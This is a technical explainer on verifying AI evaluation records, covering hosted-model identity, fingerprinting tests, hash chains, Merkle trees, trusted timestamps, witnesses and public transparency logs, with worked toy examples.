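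An example in Replicate's developer documentation requests `stability-ai/stable-diffusion:` followed by 64 characters that begin 27b93a24. If the hospital had downloaded the model, it could hash the files and compare the result with those characters. With a hosted model, it sends the characters to Replicate and receives only an answer, so it has nothing to hash. If Replicate ran a cheaper quantized copy, the request would look the same. Abraham and Bucknall make this objection to other providers' model names, which they describe as "provider-asserted", and it applies equally to a hash. Replicate's *Model versions* says that versions help guarantee consistent behaviour, but it offers no proof of which version produced an answer.

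The hash may also cover less than an evaluator assumes. Replicate's build instructions let a model's author store the weights inside the software package or have the package download them when it starts. A hash of the package covers weights stored inside it, but if the package downloads them, the hash covers only their web address. Somebody could then replace the file at that address without changing the hash. The author can prevent this by making the package check the file's digest.

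Many customers won't use a hash. According to Replicate's *Official models*, the company maintains over 100 models that customers can call without specifying a version, including Meta's Llama 3 70B. Replicate promises to keep the models' input and output formats stable, but it also keeps the models up to date.

The identifiers are still worth recording. They let an honest host keep an old version available without confusing it with a newer one, and they make the host's claim about which model it serves precise enough to disprove. Proving which model answered would require further evidence, such as hardware attestation, in which a processor uses a built-in key to sign a statement about the code it loaded.

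A host could also sign its claims. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes an addition to existing APIs in which the host hashes the customer's request and the host's response and signs the two digests together. The signature covers the whole response, including any model name in it, so the host could not plausibly deny later that it had named that model. Guan states that the scheme doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden system prompt, so the hospital would need other evidence to show that a signed claim was false.

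### Testing a service from outside

A service's answers can provide some of that evidence. In black-box fingerprinting, a tester sends prompts to the service and compares its answers with those of a known model, which can expose crude substitutions. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint check.

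Fingerprinting is much less accurate at detecting small changes to a model. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model to distinguish the original from quantized copies. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier reached about 98% when distinguishing entirely different models.

The researchers also tried a statistical test, called model equality testing, that measures how far apart two sets of answers are. The tester repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and splits them at random, then checks whether the original difference is unusually large compared with the differences between the random splits. The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when both sets came from the same model. For a smaller model, in most cases the test also flagged the quantized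 copy about 5% of the time, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a substitution. The test did better on a larger model, but when the researchers simulated a host that used the quantized copy for only 20% of its answers, detection fell to about 5% again.

Honest hosts can fail these tests too. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to various API services and to their own copies of two small models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word or word fragment gives a stronger signal, but these probabilities also vary between machines, and several providers don't reveal them. A hospital that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week would expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest host.

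Newer methods are designed to reduce both kinds of error. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ranks each answer from the service among answers from an authentic local copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods for quantization, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution when the number of queries is limited. Their queries also avoid patterns that a host could recognise, since a dishonest host could answer well-known benchmark questions with the real model and everything else with a cheaper one.

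*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect hosts that use a different model for only some answers. It adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, such as a higher temperature, then counts the individual answers that still look unlikely for the claimed model. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold calibrated on legitimate set-ups. The company reports that the method keeps false alarms under control across a range of honest providers and detects low rates of substitution with few queries. However, it treats a different default system prompt as legitimate. That suits a customer checking whether a host is cheating, but a changed system prompt can invalidate a safety result.

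The method of Zhu and colleagues needs a copy of the authentic model, which the hospital won't have if the developer keeps the weights private. The hospital could instead compare the service's December answers with those in the evaluator's March transcripts, after checking the transcripts against the digest in the signed record. A clear difference would be a reason to repeat the evaluation, even if nobody could tell whether the weights, the prompt or the filter had changed. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, given the detection rates above and the chance that the host had recognised the March prompts.

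The hospital should also read its contract before testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that a provider could apply to benchmarking.

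## Linking records into a hash chain

An evaluator that signs each record separately can still replace any of them with a backdated one. A hash chain makes this harder because each record includes the digest of the one before it, so anyone who changes one record also has to change every record after it.

### The formula

Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, and let h_0 be an agreed starting value, such as 256 zeros. The digest of the i-th record is then

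h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i).

The digest of the latest record is the chain head. It is only 256 bits long, but it depends on every record in the chain.

To link record 41 to record 40, the evaluator puts the digest of record 40 in a field of record 41 called "previous". It then signs the whole record, hashes it, and later copies the new digest into record 42. The signature has to cover the link as well as the result. Otherwise a log operator could leave out an unfavorable record and relink the others, and the evaluator's signatures on them would still verify.

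The evaluator must also decide whether the digest covers the signature. If it covers only the signed contents, a second organisation can add its own signature to record 41 later without breaking the chain. If it covers the whole envelope, a new signature changes the digest and breaks the link in record 42.

If two test runs finish together, their records might both link to the same predecessor, splitting the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by sending all entries through a single writer, which puts them in order. An evaluator could do the same.

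### A worked example

A toy hash function small enough to work by hand shows how the links behave:

h_i = (5 × h_(i−1) + x_i) mod 97

Here x_i is a test score, and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 1, and the four scores are 62, 71, 68 and 80. The last column shows the digests that result if someone later changes the second score from 71 to 79.

| Record | Score | Calculation | Digest | Digest after the change |
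|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 5 × 1 + 62 = 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 71 | 5 × 67 + 71 = 406 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 68 | 5 × 18 + 68 = 158 | 61 | 4 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 × 61 + 80 = 385 | 94 | 3 |

Record 3 contains 18 as the digest of record 2, but the altered record 2 gives 26, so the verifier knows something has changed. A verifier who had kept only the original head, 94, would also notice, because the head of the altered chain is 3.

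The toy function is easy to cheat, though. If the cheat replaces 71 and 68 with 72 and 63, the second digest becomes 19 and the third is 5 × 19 + 63 = 158, which gives 61 again. Raising the second score by 1 adds 5 to the next calculation, and lowering the third score by 5 cancels that increase. The fourth digest is still 94, so checking the head does not reveal the change.

### Why a real hash function prevents this

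The cheat worked because two different inputs to the third step, (18, 68) and (19, 63), have the same digest. This is called a collision, and finding one for SHA-256 is computationally infeasible.

Kao proves that any two different histories of equal length with the same head contain a hash collision. The proof works backwards from the head, where the digests are equal. If the inputs to the last step differ, they are a collision. If they are the same, then the last records match and so do the digests before them, and the same reasoning applies one step earlier. Because the histories differ somewhere, this process must eventually reach a collision. Anyone who could forge a history to fit an existing head could therefore also find a collision in the hash function.

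Kao's proof is less convincing for histories of different lengths, because one of the cases it counts as a collision is not one. With the toy function, placing a score of 93 before the other four gives 5 × 1 + 93 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1, the starting value. The remaining digests are then 67, 18, 61 and 94, as before. The five-record history therefore has the same head as the four-record one, even though no two different inputs have produced the same digest.

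With SHA-256, a cheat would have to find an input that hashes to the starting value, which is also infeasible. Sequence numbers are a simpler defence. The last record would be number 4 in one history and number 5 in the other, so the two final inputs would differ. Matching heads would then again mean a collision. The verifier has to check that the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps.

### Tampering that the links expose

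Suppose the log operator wants to alter the history but does not have the evaluator's private key.

- **Editing.** If the operator changes a score in record 41, the signature on that record fails. The record's digest also stops matching the one in record 42.
- **Insertion.** A new record between 41 and 42 needs a valid signature. Even if the operator reuses a genuine record from elsewhere, its sequence number and previous digest will not fit, and record 42 will still point to record 41.
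- **Reordering.** If the operator swaps records 41 and 42, both signatures remain valid, but the links no longer match. In the toy example, swapping 71 and 68 changes the head from 94 to 34.
- **Deletion in the middle.** If the operator removes record 41, record 42 still contains its digest. In the toy example, removing the 71 changes the head to 58.

*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a test of a hash chain without signatures. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. The chain exposed every reordering and raised no false alarms. It exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, missing only those at the final entry, which has no later entry to hold its digest. Because no other entry has this weakness, the 90% detection rate depends on which positions were tested. A signature would have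 exposed an edit to the final entry, but not its deletion.

### Cutting off the end

Suppose version 3 fails a new safety test and the evaluator enters the failure as record 60. The developer could give only records 1 to 59 to the hospital. Every signature, link and sequence number would be correct, because those records formed a complete chain until the evaluator added record 60.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) discusses the same weakness in the audit log of a program that screens gene-editing plans for hazards. Every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a verifier cannot distinguish a truncated log from a complete log with fewer entries. The program can therefore compare the log with a head digest and an entry count stored elsewhere. The hospital could get both from the evaluator, but that would not help if the evaluator were also hiding the failure.

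### Rewriting the whole chain

Unlike the log operator, the evaluator can change the March result, recalculate every later digest and sign all the records again. In the toy example, the chain 67, 26, 4, 3 is as valid as 67, 18, 61, 94, and nothing in either chain shows which came first.

Re-signing a chain of records takes little computation. Kao's prototype produced about 35,000 signed items per second on a single processor thread. At that speed, an evaluator could re-sign 10,000 records in about 0.3 seconds. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls both their log and its verifier can rewrite the log from any point. Their program can use a secret key in the chain's calculation, which stops someone who can write to the log but does not have the key, though it does not stop the key's owner.

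Kao's "non-equivocation" theorem rules out only two different histories with the same head. Despite what the name might suggest, a signer can still maintain two chains with different heads and show them to different people. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* test, the hash chain alone exposed none of these forks.

The chain makes rewriting riskier. With separate records, the hospital would need an original copy of record 41 to prove that the evaluator had changed it. With a chain, an original copy of any later record is enough, because its "previous" field depends on record 41. If the hospital kept record 45, the evaluator cannot produce an altered history that leads to it. Two different, validly signed versions of record 45 would be strong evidence that the evaluator, or someone with its key, had made two histories.

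However, there may be no saved copy. The remedy for both truncation and rewriting is anchoring, which means depositing the chain head with an outside party before anyone has a reason to change the history.

### Correcting a mistake

Honest evaluators need to change results too. Suppose the evaluator discovers in June that its graders missed nine harmful answers in the March test, so the correct figure is 2.9%. It should leave record 41 in place and add a superseding record, which gives the corrected result and identifies the old record by its digest:

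```
{
  "sequence":   52,
  "previous":   "sha256:a96b...",
  "supersedes": "sha256:4e71...",
  "reason":     "Graders missed harmful answers inside code",
  "changed":    ["test_code", "result"],
  "test_code":  "sha256:b8f0...",
  "result":     {"harmful": 29, "prompts": 1000}
}
```

The example omits unchanged fields. Anyone reading the chain can see both figures and the evaluator's stated time and reason for the change.

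A correction METR made on 3 March 2026 shows which fields might change. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the estimates for weak models and raise them for strong ones. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons at a 50% success rate by up to 20%.

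The error was in the analysis, so METR could recalculate the figures from its existing test runs. A superseding record would keep the digests of the test items and transcripts, and change only the result and the digest of the analysis code. The error affected many models, so METR would need to supersede every record that contains the digest of the faulty code.

METR disclosed the change. The update list in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a one-line entry for 3 March that mentions the mistake but gives no figures. The longer explanation, dated 20 March, includes a chart comparing the old and new estimates for each model. A superseding record would link the old figure, the new figure and the reason from the start.

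An evaluator should put an alternative analysis in a new record without marking the old one as superseded, because readers may otherwise think the old figure was a mistake. For example, METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers this a reasonable alternative analysis but did not replace the original estimate with it.

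Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because the test itself contained errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to finish reviewing them before it released new scores. For the next month, readers knew that the published scores were doubtful but had no corrected ones. An evaluation chain should therefore accept warning records that identify a doubtful result without giving a new figure.

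Epoch released the new version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338. The changes affected 42% of the original problems. An evaluator could regrade a model's saved answer if only the answer key was wrong, but the model would have to attempt any question that had changed. The superseding record would need a new digest for the test items, and the old score would still be accurate for the old test.

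Epoch still links to the first version of the test. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and similarly published both reviews, each with an appendix listing the differences between them.

The verifier should check that the original evaluator signed any superseding record. Otherwise, the developer could "correct" a failed test into a pass. The verifier also has to read the chain to the end, because record 41 was finished before anyone found the mistake and so cannot refer to record 52. A developer that preferred the 2% figure could hide the correction by giving the hospital only the first 51 records.

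### Removing confidential content

Sometimes an evaluator has to delete part of a record, because a transcript might contain a patient's details or instructions for making a weapon. If the text is inside the signed record, deleting it changes the record's digest and breaks the chain. The evaluator therefore has to store sensitive text separately from the start and put only its digest in the record. The evaluator can then delete the text without invalidating any links or signatures.

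Short or predictable text, such as a patient's name, needs one of the salted commitments described earlier. When the evaluator deletes the name, it also deletes the salt, so nobody can use the remaining digest to test guesses.

Another method is to encrypt the text and later destroy the key, which also makes forgotten backups of the encrypted text unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses this method, but it derives each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret. Destroying an entry's key achieves nothing if someone can derive it again from the batch key, so the paper requires the operator to destroy or replace the batch's key material. The master secret poses the same problem, since it can be used to regenerate the batch key. An evaluator that expects to delete individual transcripts might do better with a separate random key for each one, although it would have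 to store more keys.

It is less clear whether destroying a key counts as deletion under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the answer depends on jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps its data, and whether the remaining information could still identify someone.

Deletion also limits what an auditor can check. The chain still shows that the evaluator reported 20 harmful answers, but nobody can grade those answers again without the transcripts. A dishonest evaluator could use privacy as an excuse to destroy the transcripts. Any evaluator that deletes files should therefore add a record listing their digests, who approved the deletion and why. The auditor can then distinguish a planned deletion from an unexplained loss, and ask the person who approved the deletion for details.

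### Models with several parents

A chain works well for a list of test results in order. The ancestry of a model is often more complicated. Suppose the developer fine-tunes version 3 twice, once on medical text and once on computer code. It then merges the two copies, for example by averaging their weights:

```
version 3 --+--> medical copy --+
            |                   +--> merged model
            +--> coding copy ---+
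```

The merged model has two parents, so its record needs a digest for each:

h_merged = H(h_medical, h_coding, record_merged).

The linked records form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. A loop is not feasible because a record's digest has to exist before another record can include it. Changing the record for version 3 would change the digests of the records for both copies and the merged model. The merged model still needs its own safety test, as any fine-tuned copy does.

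*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that builds such a graph automatically. Software on the computers that train or process a model hashes all inputs and outputs. It runs the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can prove which code it is running. It then signs an attestation for the output with a key generated in the TEE. This attestation contains the digest of the attestation for each input that passed verification, so a fine-tuned model's attestation can point to both the original model and the new training data. A verifier can follow these links as far back as its own policy requires.

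Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning two kinds of language model: BERT, which processes text, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. In preliminary tests, the prototype made training less than 8% slower. Both models are much smaller than today's leading models, and the case studies covered fine-tuning rather than merging, so the method's overhead and reliability for a large merged model remain uncertain.

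Following a model's ancestry can also miss records. An auditor who starts from the merged model can find the medical copy, the coding copy and version 3, but not a third copy that failed its safety test and that the developer never used again, because a record points to its parents and not to its children. The developer can address this by also putting every record in one ordinary chain. Each record would then have a "previous" link for its place in the chain and "parent" links for the model's ancestry. The verifier should check the two kinds of link separately, because it is normal for two models to have the same parent, but two records with the same "previous" digest suggest that somebody is keeping two versions of the history.

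*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a simpler sequence of attestations, first for the training data, then for the model's weights, optionally for a quantized copy, and finally for the deployed service. The service then signs each of its answers. Each attestation contains the digest of the one before it, so a customer could in principle trace an answer back to the training data.

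The sequence has no stage for evaluations, but an evaluator could link a test result to the model by including the digest of the weights' attestation in the evaluation record. Recording merges would require changing the format, because the weights' attestation can link to only one earlier attestation.

Sharif published the proposal on 31 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It has a single author and is not an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a second version.

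## Timestamps, witnesses and public logs

The hospital can catch an evaluator that cuts off or rewrites its own chain only if someone outside the evaluator's control holds an earlier chain head. That party doesn't need to see the records. It could be a timestamping service, a group of witnesses or the operator of a public log, and the hospital has to trust each for something different.

### Trusted timestamps

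*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, describes the standard way to get a digital timestamp. The evaluator sends a timestamping authority the digest it wants dated and the name of the hash function. It can also send a nonce, a random number used only once. The authority checks that the digest has the right length, adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result. The evaluator then checks that the signed token contains its digest and any nonce it sent. A matching nonce rules out a replayed old token.

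Suppose the evaluator requests a token for the digest of record 41 on the afternoon of 12 March. In December, the hospital hashes record 41, compares the result with the digest in the token and checks the authority's signature. If the digests match and the signature is valid, the record existed by that afternoon, and so did the 40 records before it, because the digest depends on them.

The token doesn't show that the record was new. The evaluator could have written it in January, or run the test ten times in February and timestamped only the best result. An outsider can set an earliest date for the signature by supplying an unpredictable value. If a regulator sends the evaluator a random number on 10 March and the signed record contains that number, the evaluator must have signed the record after receiving it, though the test itself could still be older.

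The authority also doesn't know what it is dating. The protocol forbids it to examine the digest beyond checking its length, and the token doesn't name the requester. A dishonest evaluator could therefore get genuine tokens on the same afternoon for two versions of record 41, one with 2% harmful answers and one with 9%, and decide in December which to show. The timestamps would still stop the evaluator from backdating a version written later.

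The evaluator can still rewrite anything it has added since it last requested a token. If it timestamps the head every Friday, it can rewrite up to a week of records.

The hospital also relies on the authority's honesty and security, since anyone with the authority's private key can issue backdated tokens. Adams and colleagues advise against trusting any token signed with a stolen key, although the authority's audit trail may help separate real tokens from false ones. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, which would be a small burden for an evaluator with a few records a week. If the evaluator's own key is stolen, timestamps can show which signatures came before the theft.

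### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for a log with many entries. To prove that record 41 belongs to a chain of a million records, the operator has to supply the 999,959 records after it, because each one is an input to the next digest. Public logs usually use a Merkle tree instead, which makes the proof much shorter.

To build a tree for eight records, the operator hashes each record to get eight digests. It joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair to get four digests, then repeats this to get two and finally one. The last digest, called the root, is the head of the log and depends on all eight records.

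The example below again uses a toy function, which combines two neighbouring digests as (5 × left + right) mod 97. The record digests in the bottom row are invented.

```
                       69
               /                \
           66                      30
         /    \                  /    \
       8        26            11        72
      / \      /  \          /  \      /  \
    12   45   7    88      29    60  23    54

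     1    2   3     4       5     6   7     8     record
```

To prove that record 6 is in the log, the operator gives the hospital the sibling digests 29, 72 and 66. The hospital hashes its own copy of record 6, gets 60, and works upwards.

| Join with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29, for record 5 | 5 × 29 + 60 = 205 | 11 |
| 72, for records 7 and 8 | 5 × 11 + 72 = 127 | 30 |
| 66, for records 1 to 4 | 5 × 66 + 30 = 360 | 69 |

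The result matches the head, so record 6 is in the log. If the hospital's copy had the digest 61 instead, the path would end at 74. The toy function is as easy to cheat as the earlier one, but with SHA-256, a false path to the right head would require a collision.

This is called an inclusion proof. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one digest to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20 = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The saving hardly matters for an evaluator with 60 records, which could send the whole chain. The tree is more useful when many evaluators share a log.

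Real logs also have to stop anyone from passing off a pair of digests inside the tree as a record. If the operator hashed records and pairs in the same way, someone could present the two digests below a node, 64 bytes in total, as a record and prove that the log contained it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, prevents this by adding a zero byte before each record and a byte with the value one before each pair when hashing them.

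### Consistency proofs

The hospital may also want to check that the log has only grown since it last looked. Suppose the hospital saved the head, 50, when the log held six records. That head came from joining 66 (records 1 to 4) with 11 (records 5 and 6). The log now has eight records and its head is 69.

The operator supplies the digests 66, 11 and 72. The hospital first rebuilds the old head:

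5 × 66 + 11 = 341, which leaves a remainder of 50.

It then uses the same digests to rebuild the new one:

5 × 11 + 72 = 127, which leaves 30, and 5 × 66 + 30 = 360, which leaves 69.

Both calculations use the same digests, 66 and 11, so the first six records are the same in both trees. If the operator had altered record 2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different digest in place of 66, and one of the two calculations would fail.

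According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests. For a million records that is 21 digests, or 672 bytes, and the hospital doesn't have to download any records.

### Two histories

A consistency proof compares two heads that the same person has seen, so it doesn't reveal a split view, in which the operator shows different people different logs.

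Suppose the evaluator runs its own log and version 3 fails a new safety test. The regulator already knows about the test, so the evaluator shows it the log with the failure. The hospital doesn't know about the test, so the evaluator gives it a different copy of the log that shows a pass on an easier test instead.

| | Regulator's copy | Hospital's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 to 59 | The same | The same |
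| Record 60 | Version 3 fails | Version 3 passes |
| Record 61 | A coding test, linked to the failure | The same coding test, linked to the pass |

Each reader gets correct consistency proofs for its own copy. But if the regulator and the hospital compare their signed heads for the first 60 records, the heads will differ, which exposes the evaluator. If the regulator has a head for 60 records and the hospital has one for 75, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the evaluator can't produce.

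The evaluator also has to keep the two copies separate permanently, because no later head can extend both. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft about logs of users' encryption keys, calls this kind of fork permanent and easily detectable. It is easy to detect only if people with different copies compare them, and a hospital may never speak to the regulator. Exchanging heads to compare copies is called gossip. Laurie and colleagues leave gossip undefined because it is still an area of research, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

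### Witnesses

Witnesses compare heads before anyone relies on them. The operator sends each witness the new head, with a consistency proof from the last head the witness signed. The witness checks the proof, countersigns the new head and stores it. The hospital accepts a head only if it has enough countersignatures. In the example above, a witness that had countersigned the regulator's record 60 would refuse to countersign the hospital's version.

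A countersigned log head contains very little data. The example in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these countersignatures, is for a log with 20,852,163 entries. The head consists of the log's name, the number of entries and one digest, followed by signatures from the operator and a witness.

One honest witness would be enough if both the regulator and the hospital insisted on its countersignature. Since any single witness might be offline or dishonest, Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends using several and requiring N countersignatures from a fixed pool of M. Two conflicting heads would then need N countersignatures each, so at least

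2N − M

witnesses would have to sign both. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, the evaluator would need five dishonest witnesses. With a threshold of seven, it would need none, because it could show one copy to seven honest witnesses and the other copy to another seven. The threshold must therefore be more than half of the pool. The regulator and the hospital also have to use the same pool, or the evaluator could show each pool its own history.

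The formula assumes that witnesses fail independently. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small open-source machines built for witnessing. But a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and a flaw in the shared software could affect all 15 devices at once. A hospital might reasonably count them as one witness until other organisations run their own.

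An evaluator that started a log would not have to recruit witnesses from scratch. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that is already running, updates its list of logs every 15 minutes and has a process for adding new logs. The witness is a test service, though, and Geomys warns that it may have bugs.

Witnesses don't read the records. They would countersign a log full of false results as long as nobody had removed or changed an entry.

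### If the witnesses collude

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format for signed, hash-chained records of individual decisions by AI systems. The format is experimental and mainly concerns systems in use, but it includes an optional extension for evaluation results. At its highest assurance level, a witness signs a statement of the chain's identity, length, latest sequence number and head, and the time. A hospital with that signed statement would notice if the developer gave it only 59 of the chain's 60 records.

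In Abak, a witness must have a different identity and a different key from the evaluator, and the verifier must have explicitly accepted the witness as independent. Different keys alone are not enough, because one company can own many keys.

Even then, Abak acknowledges that a compromised or colluding witness can sign two conflicting heads, so the highest level of assurance applies only to the head the verifier has seen. If the witness is the evaluator's business partner, the regulator and the hospital could hold different histories, each validly witnessed. To detect this, Abak says, users need something outside AIREP, such as a public log with independent auditors, an exchange of heads between users, or several witnesses run by different organisations.

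Colluding witnesses do take a risk. Anyone who later obtains both heads will have two contradictory statements with the witnesses' own signatures on them.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known public logs contain the certificates that link websites' names to their public keys. In 2011, attackers compromised the certificate authority DigiNotar, which then issued malicious certificates. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, and Google launched its first log in 2013.

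When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a maximum delay, typically 24 hours. Several major browsers now require this timestamp before they accept a certificate. Programs called monitors download every new entry, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

Browsers can accept a log operator's promise to add a certificate within a maximum delay, instead of an inclusion proof, so a false certificate can be in use before anyone can find it in the log. The operator may also serve a head that is as old as the maximum delay, so Laurie and colleagues put the longest such period at twice the delay, or 48 hours if the delay is 24. A hospital can wait longer than a browser, so it can insist on an inclusion proof.

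Detecting false certificates in the logs depends on website owners, who know which certificates they asked for. An evaluator could similarly search a log for records forged in its name. It is harder to say who would notice a false score, since outsiders usually don't know what the score should have been.

Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues describe, is an experimental protocol and has seen little adoption. The logs that browsers rely on follow the first version, which uses the same kind of tree.

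### Rekor and SCITT

Sigstore, the signing service that insidellms uses for evaluation results, has a public log called Rekor, which records signatures on software and other files. An evaluator could register its records there. OmniWitness, the forerunner of ArmoredWitness, monitored Rekor and other logs.

Rekor mixes entries from many unrelated signers, so its operator cannot know that an evaluator's record 60 should follow its record 59. The evaluator's own links and sequence numbers are still needed to reveal a missing record.

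The IETF's more general design is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) describes the design. It is a Proposed Standard, the first stage of the IETF's standards process. Its examples come from software supply chains, but the format can hold signed statements about anything, including evaluation records.

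An issuer, such as an evaluator, signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature against its list of trust anchors and applies its registration policy, which could, for example, reject any evaluation record without a sample size or a scoring rule. The service then adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The hospital can check the receipt without contacting the service. The standard's example receipt comes from a log with eight entries and contains three digests, like the proof for record 6 above.

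The service must also put its policy and trust anchors in the log, so an auditor can find out which rules applied in March even if the service has changed them since. Each statement names its subject, so the hospital could search for everything registered about version 3, including corrections.

Birkholz and colleagues require that a service show everyone the same log, but they leave the method to whoever builds it. A hospital can't tell from compliance with the standard alone which witnesses or other safeguards a service uses, so it should ask. They also warn that issuers may submit only some of their statements, and that the log may not list statements in the order they were signed. To address selective submission, they propose that readers reject statements that have no receipt. This would stop the developer from advertising an unregistered pass, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden failure,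 because the developer never presents that result to readers.

### An out-of-date head

A valid head can still be too old. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working service that lets people look up each other's encryption keys by email address. A malicious operator could hand out a false key and read the messages people encrypt with it. The service therefore puts every key in a log, and users can run a monitoring command that lists all keys registered for their address.

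The first published version of that command checked the signature on the head but not the head's age. An operator who added a false key on Tuesday could have given the user Monday's head, which had a valid signature and would have made the list look normal. Valsorda reports the flaw as an omission in the code and doesn't describe anyone exploiting it. The fix added about 15 lines of code that check the time on the witnesses' countersignatures.

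The hospital needs the same check, because otherwise the developer could offer a genuine head from before version 3 failed its test. The hospital should decide in advance how old a head may be, for example two days. The operator then has to publish a fresh head even when there is nothing new to log, as Valsorda's service does once a day. Otherwise the hospital could not distinguish a week with no new entries from a week with a hidden one.

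### What a public log gives away

Publishing evaluation records can reveal information that the developer has good reason to keep secret. Laurie and colleagues note that certificate logs expose website names that outsiders might not otherwise discover, and that some of these names give clues about the software the site runs. Similarly, publishing a record for "Version 4" before the model's release would reveal that it exists.

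The evaluator could log salted commitments instead of records. It should use a new salt for every submission, because matching digests would reveal that two entries refer to the same data. But then the hospital couldn't find the entries about version 3 either. Valsorda solved the same problem for email addresses with a verifiable random function (VRF), a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the public key. The hospital could ask the operator, who holds the private key, for the hash of "Version 3" and find every entry that carries it. Competitors who guessed "Version 4" couldn't test the guess without asking the operator, who could refuse to answer until the model's release.

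The timing of entries would still be visible. If a log received 300 entries in a week after a quiet month, competitors might guess that a release was close. A second run of the same length a few days after the first might suggest that the first went badly.

The evaluator can hide this by keeping its log private and publishing a salted commitment to the current head at fixed intervals, such as every hour, whether or not it has added any records. Outsiders would see only a meaningless digest. Each commitment needs a new salt, because an unchanged head would otherwise give the same digest and reveal that the evaluator had added nothing. The evaluator could later reveal the salt and head for a given hour and use an inclusion proof to show that a record was already in the log by then.

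Commitments take little storage. Hourly commitments add up to 8,760 digests a year, or about 280 kilobytes. For a log of fast-moving AI agents, one commitment every 50 milliseconds would take about 55 megabytes a day.

The greater drawback is that outsiders can check much less. Witnesses cannot tell whether one salted digest extends another, so the evaluator could rewrite its history between two and three o'clock without anyone noticing at the time. An auditor could discover this only by obtaining the salts and heads for both hours. The auditor should ask for every salt and head, since a dishonest evaluator would reveal only those that agreed. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that each hidden head extends the last one, but they would add complexity and computation.

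Mixing random dummy entries into a public log would also disguise the pace of testing, and witnesses could still check the log for consistency. But a random dummy looks like a commitment to a failed test, so if the evaluator declined to open an entry and said it was a dummy, an auditor could not check the claim. The evaluator could avoid this by making each dummy a salted commitment to the word "empty", which it could open like any other entry.

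A developer usually needs secrecy only until a model's release. The evaluator could agree to open every commitment about version 4 on its release day, so customers could check the earlier history before buying the model.

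## Changing, revoking and replacing signing keys

The hospital may need only one public key to check the evaluator's records in December, but an auditor checking the same records in ten years may need several, because signing keys rarely last as long as the records they sign. Certificates expire, employees with access to a key leave, thieves copy keys, and researchers find weaknesses in algorithms. Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) point out in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* that some organisations have to archive signed data for 30 years or more, and that any of these problems makes forgery more likely during that time.

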